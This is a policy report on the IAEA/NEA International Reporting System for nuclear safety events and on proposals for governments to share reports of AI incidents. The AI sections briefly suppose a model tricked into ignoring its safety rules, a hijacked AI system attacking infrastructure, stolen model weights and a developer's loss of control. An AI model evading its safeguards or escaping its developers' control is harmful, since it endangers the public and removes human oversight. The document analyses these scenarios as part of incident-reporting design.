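# The IAEA/NEA International Reporting System for Operating Experience as a model for sharing AI incidents between governments

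## What the International Reporting System is and how a report passes through it

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) is the channel through which governments confidentially share reports of safety events at their nuclear power plants. "Operating experience" is the industry's term for what people learn from events, faults and near misses while plants run. Two intergovernmental bodies run the system jointly: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which hosts the database, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) near Paris, which belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. Participation is voluntary. The IAEA counted 37 participating countries in 2022, and the NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2020) lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan among the members. This membership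 partly explains why people who write about AI policy look to the IRS. Some of them want governments to share reports of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, and the IRS's members, some of them open rivals, already do something similar for reactors.

### Beznau and Three Mile Island

Before the IRS existed, a regulator could easily miss a foreign event that bore directly on its own plants. Rogovin and Frampton's *Three Mile Island*, the January 1980 report of a special inquiry for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), details one such case at the Beznau plant in Switzerland. On 20 August 1974, the reactor was running at full power when one of its two turbine generators tripped. Temperature and pressure in the cooling loop rose fast, and two relief valves opened, one of which failed to close again.

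The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the water in the loop under pressure. A leak there misleads anyone watching the gauges, because the water level in the tank rises while the reactor is losing coolant. As steam escapes, the pressure falls and water elsewhere in the loop starts to boil, and the steam that forms there pushes water up into the pressurizer. At Beznau the level passed 100% and stayed off the scale for three to five minutes. The emergency pumps started only after about twelve minutes, because their automatic trigger needed low pressure and a low level together. Luckily, the operators had spotted the open valve within two or three minutes and shut off the line.

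On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, a plant from a different manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level rose here too, but this time the emergency pumps started. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had enough water, so they cut the pumps back. Two hours passed before anyone closed off the valve, and the core suffered severe damage.

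The NRC knew nothing of Beznau at the time. Westinghouse, which had designed the Swiss plant, analysed the event at its Brussels office and sent the report to colleagues in Pittsburgh, where it stayed. The analysts had found that every protection system worked properly. Denton (1980), in the NRC memo *Reference by Dr. Pigford to Westinghouse Warning*, gives two probable reasons why Westinghouse did not send the report to the regulator: the plant had responded as expected, and no rule required the company to send it. Westinghouse formally told the NRC on 10 April 1979, thirteen days after the accident. That July, Lanning (1979), in *Additional Precursor Event*, added Beznau to the accident's precursors, the industry's word for events or conditions that seem minor but could lead to an accident if other things went wrong. Plant operators got the report in September, five years after the event,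 when Ross (1979), in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, sent it to every holder of an American power reactor licence.

A reporting channel might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Rogovin and Frampton think the earlier warnings should have led to better guidance for operators, but that nobody can know whether the crew would have used it, since the crew disregarded so much of the evidence in front of them.

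Their inquiry also found two warnings that reached people who could act on them but did no good. In April 1971 H. Dopchie, whose organisation reviewed reactors for the Belgian government, wrote to the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, about this same fault. He asked about a leak at the top of a Westinghouse pressurizer that would make the water level rise while the emergency pumps failed to start. The Commission corresponded with him for over a year and decided, based on Westinghouse's analyses, that the problem was not significant. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had asked how an operator would interpret the gauge. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a Babcock & Wilcox plant like Three Mile Island. The operators also stopped the emergency pumps, but the reactor was at very low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.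 Two branches of the NRC, the manufacturer and the plant's staff all investigated the event, but one group's concerns did not reach the others. An international exchange is a remedy for what went wrong after Beznau, but it would have done little about Dopchie's letter and nothing about Davis-Besse.

### How the system came about, and what it binds states to

Official accounts differ on when the IRS began. The NEA and IAEA write that the NEA established an exchange in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, and that OECD countries formally approved it in 1981 as the Incident Reporting System. The IAEA's safety guide on operating experience feedback dates the system's creation to 1979–1980 and describes it as a response to the failings the accident exposed. These accounts are broadly compatible. An OECD text from the 1980s describes reporting arrangements that ran on trial from 1980, so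 the NEA probably had the plan first and the accident gave states a reason to use it. In 1979, the presidential commission on the accident also called for a programme of systematic assessment of operating experience, a recommendation that the National Operating Experience and Learning Group (2015) quotes in its industry guide.

In 1983 the IAEA extended the system to all its member states with a nuclear power programme. In 1995 the first comprehensive database went into service, and the IAEA took over handling and checking reports. A web version replaced the CD-ROMs and paper copies in 2006. The present name, which kept the same initials, dates from 2009 (2010 in the IAEA's guide) and was meant to reflect a wider interest in experience of all kinds.

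The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant* sets out the founding rules for the exchange. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment without legal force, and under this one governments should have their authorities exchange information "in accordance with their own rules". Within that limit, the attached guidelines require participants to report any incident that meets the common criteria. They should send either a short report within a month, followed by a detailed one, or a detailed report within about three months. The NEA's staff should pass each report on within three working days. They may also approach a country about an unreported incident they have learned of elsewhere, if it seems to meet the criteria. A country without reactors may join as an observer and read everything if it promises to report once it has a reactor.

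A later treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, created legal duties to report and share operating experience. Article 19 of the convention, in force since 1996, obliges parties to take "appropriate steps" to ensure that licence holders report incidents significant to safety to their regulator in good time, that operating experience is collected and analysed and the conclusions acted on, and that important experience is shared through existing mechanisms with international bodies and with other operators and regulators. The passage on sharing does not name the IRS, list the events to be shared or set a deadline. A state must therefore take part in some kind of exchange, but keeps its discretion over whether to share any particular event.

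Domestic law can narrow that discretion for operators. *The Role of the UK National Coordinators* (2021), by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, explains that every British nuclear site licence contains a condition on reporting incidents, and that ONR expects an operator's arrangements under that condition to include reporting to the international systems. Reporting is therefore less voluntary for a British power company than for the United Kingdom itself.

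### The path of one report

The same ONR guidance describes the steps a report goes through. First, something goes wrong at a plant and the operator notifies the regulator under its licence. At this stage the event is one of many entries in a national database.

The national coordinator, a person or office, then chooses, writes and submits the country's reports. In Britain a government department appoints the coordinators and ONR supplies the staff. The coordinators filter ONR's incident database by safety category and severity rating, and hold regular screening meetings with the operators. The formal test is whether the coordinator considers the event to be of international interest. ONR's more practical advice is that the best reason to share an event is that it has taught somebody something new.

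Behind this judgement stand the reporting criteria. The OECD guidelines of the 1980s had eight:

- a significant release of radioactive material, or exposure to it
- significant degradation of a safety-related system
- significant deficiencies in design, construction, operation or safety evaluation
- generic problems, including a series of incidents that are individually unimportant
- significant measures that a regulator takes as a result of reported incidents
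- incidents without serious consequences that come close to being near misses
- unusual external events, such as an earthquake or flood beyond what the plant's safe shutdown allows for, or an aircraft crash
- incidents that attract significant public interest, if they bear directly on plant safety

The Beznau event would have qualified under this list. The examples under the second heading include the loss of a relief valve's function during operation, and under the sixth, an event can qualify even if the plant coped with it. By 2020 the NEA and IAEA described the test more loosely, as covering events of safety significance and events from which others can learn. They stressed low-level events, near misses and recurring faults. The current rules are in the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022).

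After the coordinator picks an event, the report has to be written. According to ONR, the operator has mostly done this, because it knows best what happened. When the coordinator writes the report instead, the operator and site inspectors both have input. If the matter is urgent, a short preliminary report can go out within a month of the event. The main report originally had a deadline of about three months, but according to the IAEA's guide, readers in the 1980s wanted fuller and better reports, so the system relaxed the deadline. If new facts emerge, a follow-up report is issued. A coordinator who sees the same problem behind several events can write one "generic" report covering all of them.

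The main report follows a fixed form. ONR's template begins with a one-line title and an abstract of no more than about 25 lines, then a narrative of how the event unfolded. A safety assessment covers what happened and what could have happened, which barriers failed or weakened, and which barrier stopped the sequence. At Beznau, that barrier was the isolation valve and the operators who thought to close it. The report then sets out the direct causes, the root causes that made them possible, the lessons, and the corrective actions, whether immediate, interim or meant to prevent a recurrence. Finally, the coordinator adds search codes that classify the event under nine headings, including the state of the plant beforehand, the systems and components that failed, the type of error and the recovery. The codes come from the IAEA's 106-page *Manual for IRS Coding* (2022). They let an engineer in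 Korea find every reported failure of a given kind of valve without knowing which countries had one.

British coordinators try to keep the text general enough to avoid export controls, since a detailed account of reactor equipment can count as controlled technology. They upload the report in English, and the IAEA may review it and send comments. The coordinators check with the operator before making any substantial change in response. IAEA staff also check the coding for consistency. The report then enters the database, and an automatic e-mail alerts the registered users.

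Each country decides what to do with the reports it receives. Coordinators circulate them at home, and IAEA safety standards require plant operators to obtain and evaluate relevant experience from other installations. The coordinators also meet every year. The October 2023 meeting lasted four days at the NEA's headquarters, according to the IAEA's announcement, *Technical Meeting for National Coordinators of the International Reporting System*. Country representatives presented recent events to coordinators, regulators, operators and technical organisations, and a closing session was open only to the coordinators and their alternates. The coordinators also select events and topics for deeper analysis. Past studies have covered human actions, fires, shutdown procedures and common-mode failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems. A European Union clearinghouse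 in Petten, in the Netherlands, writes its own studies from IRS reports. About every three years, the IAEA and NEA publish a digest known as the Blue Book, which describes the period's lessons in general terms, mainly for senior officials.

### Who may read the reports

The public may read the Blue Book but not the reports. The agencies issue passwords according to users' need to know. The main readers are regulators and their technical support organisations, but operators, reactor vendors, research institutes and universities can also obtain access. National coordinators control access for users in their own country, and users may not pass reports to anyone without authorisation. The early rules had two access grades. Reports were "Restricted" by default, which let the receiving authority circulate them within its own country for official purposes. A reporting country could ask for "Confidential",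 which limited them to named recipients.

The NEA and IAEA give two reasons for the restriction. The first is that the reports are useful mainly to technical experts. This is a weak reason, because it explains why few outsiders would want to read the reports but not why they should be barred from doing so. The second is that restricted access encourages people in the nuclear community to be open with each other, including about what went wrong and what the plant did about it.

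The Beznau papers support this second reason, but they also show how confidentiality can keep important information from the public. When the NRC obtained the papers after the accident, the Swiss government could designate them as proprietary, and the NRC at first planned to mention the event publicly only in one Swiss-approved statement. That statement left out the rising water level, the detail that mattered. Members of the special inquiry and others objected, and the restriction was lifted. Rogovin and Frampton still acknowledged that foreign governments will refuse to send such information if they cannot rely on confidentiality.

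### Three other nuclear channels

People outside the field easily confuse the IRS with other arrangements, and for anyone designing a new system, the most important distinction is between the IRS and emergency notification. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, a government must warn others of an accident whose radioactive release may cross its borders. Warnings must go out quickly, while few facts are known, so that the recipients can protect their own people. The IRS is for sharing experience after any emergency is over, and its reports are useful for their analysis, which may take months. The IAEA's guide expressly excludes notification under the Convention. A single form could hardly serve both purposes, because a root cause analysis is no use to a neighbouring government that has to decide tonight whether to keep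 children indoors.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is for the public. The IAEA and NEA developed it in 1990 to give the industry, the media and citizens a common measure of how serious an event is, somewhat like earthquake magnitude. An INES rating is a number from 0 to 7 and doesn't explain what can be learned from the event. British coordinators use the ratings to search for events to report to the International Reporting System, but a low rating is a poor reason to skip an event, because a precursor is by definition something that looked minor.

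The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) runs the system most similar to the IRS, a database of events with briefings and reports based on them. WANO's members are the companies that operate the plants, whereas the IRS is the regulators' own exchange. Operators can generally use both systems, but the NEA and IAEA point out that regulators have fewer sources available to them.

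## How well the system works

For the IRS to prevent a repeat of an event, a state has to report it, the report has to arrive in time and make sense to outsiders, someone abroad has to act on the report, and that action has to make a plant safer. The evidence is fairly good for the first step and gets weaker with each later one.

### How much states report

States send about half as many reports as they did in the 1980s, although the system has gained members and the world has more reactors. According to NEA and IAEA figures for 1981 to 2018, states sent an average of 169 reports a year in 1981–1990, 118 in the 1990s, 77 in the 2000s and 83 between 2011 and 2018. They sent 97 in the first year, 231 in the busiest year (1985) and only 63 in 2002. In 2018 they sent 77, and the total had passed 4,300.

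Around 1991 the world had some 412 power reactors and the IRS received about 160 reports a year, or one for every two and a half years of reactor operation. By 2018, with about 450 reactors, the rate had fallen to one for every six years. Regulators in some countries receive 10 to 30 event reports per reactor each year, according to the IAEA's *Operational safety experience feedback by means of unusual event reports* (1996). If that still holds, between one in 60 and one in 180 domestic reports reaches the IRS. This small share doesn't show that states are hiding anything, because coordinators are supposed to pick only events that would interest other countries.

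The averages conceal differences between countries, and the Blue Book, by design, does not compare them. The International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts that advises the IAEA, reviewed the exchange in the IAEA's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008). The panel found that some countries often fail to report valuable experience at all. It acknowledged that a country may withhold reports for fear of looking bad, and considered this unacceptable.

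An NEA task group reviewed the exchange in 2006, and the NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015) kept the group's findings unchanged. The group noted that some countries reported only events of high safety significance, while others also reported less significant ones. Translation and a shortage of staff also hindered the exchange.

The NEA and IAEA write that nobody can link a rise or fall in the number of reports to a change in safety, so the falling counts are not evidence of safer plants. They are right, because a report exists only if something went wrong and somebody noticed it, thought it worth sharing and found time to write it up. For example, reports of faults in emergency diesel generators, which supply a plant when the grid fails, rose from four in 2013 to twelve in 2015. The agencies connect the increase with the 2011 accident at Fukushima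 Daiichi in Japan, after which operators paid more attention to emergency power and reported more about it.

### Whether the reports are clear and on time

The best reports contain something that an engineer elsewhere would be unlikely to think of. The NEA and IAEA summarise a 2017 event, without naming the plant, in which workers were coating power cables with a fire retardant that conducted electricity. Dust from the work drifted into a closed electrical cabinet nearby and eventually caused a fault that set off some safety systems and disabled the emergency injection of water into the reactor. Plants usually guard against stray material when a system is open, but this cabinet was shut.

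Many reports were less useful, at least in the 2000s. INSAG found their quality uneven and thought countries did not follow the guidelines closely enough. Readers abroad sometimes could not work out what the problem was, what had caused it or what the plant had done about it. When they asked, they often got no answer or a poor one. The NEA's task group added that vague terms and missing details slow down the people who screen reports and may lead them to overlook a report's relevance to their own plants. By 2008 the IAEA had set up a group to check incoming reports for completeness, accuracy and consistency.

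INSAG also thought that reports came too late and that countries should not wait to solve every problem before writing them. It suggested sending the facts at once, an assessment later and the corrective actions last. Asking for faster reports conflicts with the earlier decision to relax the deadlines so that reports would be fuller. Sending several reports avoids the conflict but makes more work for the coordinators. The IRS already allowed preliminary and follow-up reports, so INSAG was mostly asking countries to use them. Neither INSAG nor the task group measured the delays, so their criticism rests on the judgement of people who used the system.

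### What recipients do with them

INSAG believed that only a few per cent of IRS reports had led to specific action in another country, though it admitted that its data were limited. At 80 reports a year, that would be perhaps two to four. Some inaction is unavoidable, since a fault in one reactor design may be irrelevant to most others. But INSAG suspected that other causes included unclear reports, too few people with access to them, and countries with no proper procedure for using foreign experience. It had seen some countries act on an event while others did nothing, for no obvious reason.

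A better figure was hard to get because so few countries reported back. A coordinator who sent a report to the IAEA would not normally learn whether anyone had changed a valve or a procedure because of it. INSAG said this was partly because the system then had no set process for such feedback.

Several regulators have procedures for reviewing the reports. The NEA describes how Bel V, the technical arm of the Belgian regulator, screens foreign events, can send plant operators formal requests for action and follows up their answers. Canada's regulator reviews every international report for relevance to its own type of reactor, and a dedicated group at Finland's regulator recommends whether the country's utilities need to act. Japan's regulator uses lessons from IRS reports in its inspections, according to Kataoka's *Operating Experience Feedback Activities in International Organizations*. These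 accounts come from the regulators themselves and don't show how often a plant changes as a result of a report.

Direct evidence of such a change is scarce. The IAEA's 1996 publication includes a Spanish list of actions taken in response to IRS reports, such as fitting a second check valve to stop hot water flowing backwards into emergency injection pipes, and regularly venting gas that could disable the pumps. The list has no plant names or dates, and some entries, such as replacing a cracked component, look more like repairs at the plant that had the event than precautions taken elsewhere. The NEA and IAEA's review of 2015–2017 describes a case with a clearer benefit, in which a plant avoided installing poor-quality replacement bearings that could have caused several emergency diesel generators to fail. The agencies credit the effective use of operating experience, but do not specify whether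 that experience came from an IRS report.

### Events that keep happening

The same review contains considerable evidence that some lessons were not retained. For this edition, consultants met in Vienna twice in 2018 and sorted the 246 reports from the three years into overlapping categories. Human performance was a factor in 153 reports (62%), and weak management and oversight in 75. The consultants then looked for lessons across each category, which made many of the lessons very general. One is that operators should "develop and maintain a questioning attitude". That may suit the senior officials who read the Blue Book, but an engineer would need the underlying reports.

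In 38 of the reports, somebody had failed to use earlier experience properly or carry out corrective actions. At one plant, two pressurizer relief valves, the kind that stuck open at Beznau and Three Mile Island, failed to close during a test because circuit boards had overheated. Similar overheating had occurred a few years earlier, but the plant had not taken it into account because it happened at a different type of plant. Another plant installed a brass valve in a steam system despite an industry notice that ammonia in steam attacks copper alloys, apparently because the system was not classed as important to safety. A third plant shut down automatically after losing outside power. The same thing had happened two years before, and the staff had attributed it to an "unknown equipment cause" without a full investigation.

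Not all of this counts against the IRS. Some of the neglected experience was the plant's own, and the agencies do not specify how much of the rest had come through the international system. But they concede that events similar to those of previous years recurred, which suggests to them that plants had not always applied the lessons. Around the time the IAEA set up INSAG, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had already observed that incidents with similar root causes kept occurring, according to Nuclear Engineering International. INSAG repeated the point in 2008, when events were still recurring even though every party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety had declared that it had a programme for learning from experience.

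However, repeat events only reveal cases where plants failed to learn from earlier reports. The database misses most of the successes, because a plant that reads about a faulty valve and replaces its own has no event to report.

### Blayais and Fukushima

On 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the flood defences of the Blayais nuclear plant in south-west France. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan later included the event in a commentary on lessons for Japanese regulation. The water flooded Units 1 and 2. All four reactors lost a 225-kilovolt outside power supply, and Units 2 and 4 also lost their 400-kilovolt lines and switched to emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted.

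The Blayais flood looks like the sort of event the IRS was built for, and extreme floods were among the reporting criteria. It is unclear whether France reported it through the IRS, and outsiders cannot check.

The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, found that Japanese operators knew about the flood at Blayais. European countries greatly strengthened their plants against extreme external events after the flood, and Carnegie concluded that TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, could and should have done the same. It also criticised the Japanese regulator of the time for failing to review TEPCO's simulations.

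The useful lesson from Blayais was that water entering a plant can disable several safety systems at once, including the backups. That applies in Japan as much as in France, though it is easier to see in hindsight. An engineer in 2000 could have set Blayais aside because a storm surge in an estuary and a tsunami have different causes, and because the French reactors were of a different type from the Japanese ones. Those reasons are much like the ones that led another plant to ignore the overheated circuit boards.

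The information was shared, by whatever route, and the failure came afterwards. A faster or more detailed report would not have fixed that. The IRS also gave other countries no way to make TEPCO or its regulator explain how they had responded to the information. It took an accident to make operators in many countries recheck their flood defences. The NEA and IAEA describe one plant where such a review, using better geological data, found that part of an upstream canal embankment could give way in an earthquake. The site was not designed to withstand the resulting flood, which could have led to a severe accident.

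### What reviewers asked for and what changed

INSAG and the NEA's task group largely agreed that the international system was better at collecting reports than at getting anyone to use them. INSAG wanted readers to have a proper way to put questions to the reporting country, and each national coordinator to report back on what their country had done about every event. It also asked for more money and staff, and for a high-level international group to steer the work. The task group made 21 recommendations, including a management board to oversee the various international systems and a yearly screening of all events for safety significance.

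Some of this had happened by 2015, according to the NEA. The agencies had revised the IRS guidelines in 2010, improved the search function and made it possible to enter follow-up actions in the database. The parallel reporting system for nuclear fuel facilities, which had relied on paper, had moved to the web.

The list also included the European Union's clearinghouse, founded in 2008, which produces quarterly reports as well as its topical studies. Bel V uses these alongside the original IRS reports. This seems a sensible way to handle the shortage of readers, especially for countries with only a few reactors, because one team can search many reports for patterns that each regulator would otherwise have to find alone. The studies still depend on what countries choose to submit, and on someone in each country acting on the conclusions.

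Neither the management board nor INSAG's high-level group appears on the NEA's list. The database now has a place to record follow-up actions, but that doesn't oblige anyone to fill it in. In 2020 the NEA and IAEA were still urging countries to "close the feedback loop" and pay more attention to corrective actions. Similar advice goes back to the 1980s. *Nuclear Power Safety: International Measures in Response to Chernobyl Accident*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that after the accident an expert group recommended that the IAEA upgrade its incident reporting system and analyse the reports extensively. The most likely reason for the slow progress is staff time. Writing up 80 events a year is little work when many countries share it, but each country has to read all 80, decide which ones matter and follow up with its operators.

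### Whether plants are safer for it

Nuclear plants became safer over the decades in which the IRS developed. According to a 2006 assessment quoted by the NEA, accident precursors had become rarer and less severe than ten to twenty years before, and the extensive use of lessons from operating experience was one of the main reasons. INSAG, too, credited operating experience, along with new technology.

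Neither body isolated the effect of the IRS, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Operators also learn from their own plants, from national programmes and from WANO, and over the same years they improved their training and equipment. Nearly every country with power reactors belongs to the IRS, so there is no good comparison group. The NEA and IAEA claim that greater awareness from operating experience has led to "numerous improvements to equipment, procedures and training" at many plants, but they do not list cases in which an IRS report was the cause.

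The best argument for the system is therefore that it costs little and could prevent a terrible accident. INSAG made a similar argument when it asked for more funding, saying that a small investment could bring a large return in avoided accidents. This is reasonable, and even two to four useful reports a year might justify the effort if one of them concerned a fault that could melt a core. But the argument rests on how bad an accident could be, so it would apply equally well to a system that had not yet prevented anything.

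### Secrecy and candour

Much of this uncertainty comes from keeping the reports closed. Outsiders cannot compare countries, check INSAG's estimate of a few per cent or trace what happened to a particular event. Even if a university researcher gets access, others would struggle to check the work.

The clearest published criticism comes from official bodies. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted in *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991) that the public could not see certain information about reactors in foreign countries. INSAG was more worried about access for professionals. It wanted every expert with safety duties to be able to read IRS reports directly. It also called for more openness in separate NEA databases on subjects such as fires and pipe failures, whose data only the participating countries could see. The NEA's task group agreed that this restriction severely limited the exchange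 of information.

Some evidence supports the agencies' argument that restricting access encourages candour. The dispute over the Beznau papers shows that the concern is real, and WANO's members concluded that confidentiality made their exchange more useful, a view that INSAG treated with respect. But the system was closed when INSAG complained that countries held back embarrassing events, so confidentiality clearly isn't enough to ensure candour, though it may be necessary.

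Open reporting also works in some places. The NEA says the sources Bel V screens include notices published by the American regulator and reports on the websites of the French regulator and its technical institute. But these regulators can compel their operators to report, so their openness is poor evidence of what a government would volunteer about its own plants. A fair test would compare what states disclose about similar events under open and closed rules, but no such study seems to exist.

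The agencies could publish how many reports each country submits, how long they take to arrive and how many lead to a recorded action elsewhere. That could settle some of the argument about how well the system works without releasing the reports themselves. Countries might object to the comparison, and some might pad their figures with trivial events.

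## Proposals for governments to share reports of AI incidents

Nobody seems to have published a plan for copying the IRS for AI. People who write about AI incidents mention nuclear power as one precedent among several. For example, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power. The paper's case for reporting starts from normal accident theory, the idea that complex systems will sooner or later fail badly. Audits before a model's release may not prevent every incident, so somebody has to collect reports of the incidents that happen afterwards.

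The closest proposals come from think tanks, governments and AI companies, most of them in 2026, and they serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, offers a useful way to sort them. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often lump together. Suppose a company discovers a trick that makes its model ignore its safety rules. Telling other developers so that they can check their own models is information sharing, which is continuous, runs in all directions and depends on trust. If somebody uses the trick to cause serious harm and the company has to notify a regulator, that is incident reporting, which follows a specific event, runs from company to authority and is usually required by law. Incident response is the urgent work of blocking the trick and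 limiting the damage, done mostly by the company's own staff.

Despite its name, the IRS is mainly information sharing in this sense. The report that a British power company must send its regulator is closer to what the Forum calls incident reporting. The Forum would also have companies share near misses and precursors voluntarily, because a broad legal duty to report could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and make companies less willing to volunteer early signs of trouble.

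A warning from one government to another does not fit neatly into any of the Forum's categories. It follows a specific event, as incident reporting does, but its purpose is to help the recipient respond. The most advanced plans are for warnings of this kind.

### Emergency notification

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh give provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They wrote after President Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in 2026, when no such channel existed. In one of their scenarios, criminals steal a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and copies spread across the world's networks. In another, a hijacked AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries at once. American officials would then need to quickly reach Chinese officials who understand the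 technology, before either side mistakes an accident for an attack.

The existing hotlines are poorly suited to sharing reports of AI incidents. A call on the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice, and the people on the line may not be able to judge the significance of an AI failure. Political disputes also interfere with the use of hotlines. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001.

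They define an AI incident narrowly, as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance. It would also leave out most of what the IRS collects, since faults that safeguards catch rarely need an urgent response.

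The design follows seven principles. The channel would include only the United States and China, because they lead in frontier AI and more parties would bring more agendas. It would carry only technical facts about incidents, and both sides would use it routinely between emergencies to keep it working. The two governments would take part voluntarily, with no enforceable commitments. The channel would cover risks they share, such as theft by third parties or loss of control over a system, but not attacks attributed to a state, which would be handled elsewhere. Both governments would formally recognise it and provide for its renewal, and civilian agencies would run it. It could later take on more tasks or members.

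Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department host the American end of the line, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier AI developers. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so the nuclear precedent is arms control rather than reactor safety. For the Chinese end, they propose either the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, or the regulator as the main host. They want technical staff close to the line so that experts can see a message without it first going to the top of the government.

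China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier channels. Karson and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it. As signs that both do, they cite Washington's greater concern about frontier models since Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model, and China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. That may be enough to get a channel set up, but given what happened to the hotlines, it is less likely to ensure that both sides use it in a crisis. A voluntary channel would not oblige either side to answer, although the nuclear equivalent, the Convention on Early Notification, does oblige governments to warn each other.

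Karson and Koh also admit that neither country has a good way to learn about AI incidents at home. They would still start building a channel now, because the risks are growing and the work takes time. This seems right for a cheap telephone line, though officials could only use it to share incidents they had been told about.

The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to build something like it. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Within a week, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical,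 except that the White House wrote of "SI incidents", using the president's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Each government described the channel in a single sentence that did not define an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

In mid-November the US-China channel for AI incidents was still a plan. Bessent described it as one at a gala in New York on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents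 involving its own models. If the final terms say the same, they will not cover warnings from one country about the other's models. For example, American officials may well be the first to know when criminals in America misuse a Chinese model.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the US and China need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Karson and Koh want routine exchanges for the same reason. If officials used those exchanges to review past failures, they would begin to serve some of the IRS's functions, though only for two countries.

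An undated and unsigned policy brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, has the most exact rules of any of these proposals. A government would report within 48 hours if an AI system had caused any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses of more than $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour

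Reports would go through existing secure national contact points. Each would include a short summary of the failure, its impact, whether anyone had contained it and what would happen next, along with a model card (the developer's standard description of the model). Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, much as in the IRS. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports, so companies might be judging incidents involving their own or competitors' products.

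Exact thresholds are easy to apply, but these look badly chosen. Many ordinary frauds cost more than $200,000, so a government that followed the rule could be sending reports constantly. Near misses would not count. The stuck valve at Beznau hurt nobody, so under rules like these it could have qualified only because of the cost of the interruption.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, offer a more careful test. It has eight steps, which an assessor takes in order:

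1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? Military uses, for instance, are not.
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes to the international level at once.
4. Should the assessor judge it alone or as part of a pattern of related events?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
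6. If the harm is below the threshold, do countries still need to coordinate to stop it spreading?
7. Is there irreversible harm with consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a poorly controlled risk that matters to other developers or countries? If so, it justifies an alert.

The third step matters most for speed. A developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights probably cannot see what the thieves do next. If the rules made it wait for confirmed harm before reporting, the warning would come too late to act on. The eighth step would cover an event like the one at Beznau, so this test is broader than the IAPS definition.

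Gomez and Machado applied the test to real incidents and found that much of the difficulty was getting the facts. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. Spotting a pattern across several companies' models requires compatible data from all of them. The test is meant to determine when to escalate an incident, but using it still requires a channel for escalation.

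### Experience sharing

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has made the proposal closest in purpose to the IRS. On 28 October 2026, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, he suggested a pilot in which countries would exchange reports of serious AI failures and near misses. His model was aviation, where investigators study both kinds of event to improve safety, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

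Wong's main argument was that governments get most of their information about the safety of frontier models from the companies that build them, although the businesses and public bodies that use the models also see them fail. Many of these failures fall outside existing reporting rules because nobody was hurt. Wong therefore wants reports from users. This resembles nuclear practice, because a power company is also the user of a reactor that somebody else designed. But a plant's engineers can open a valve to find out why it stuck, whereas a bank that uses a model over the internet can usually describe only what the model did.

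Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what each report should contain. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports, and find out what works before considering a wider system. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that participation would be voluntary and that the exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial interests. Wong set no deadline for reports and did not settle who could read them. This is reasonable for a pilot, and the IRS also began with a trial.

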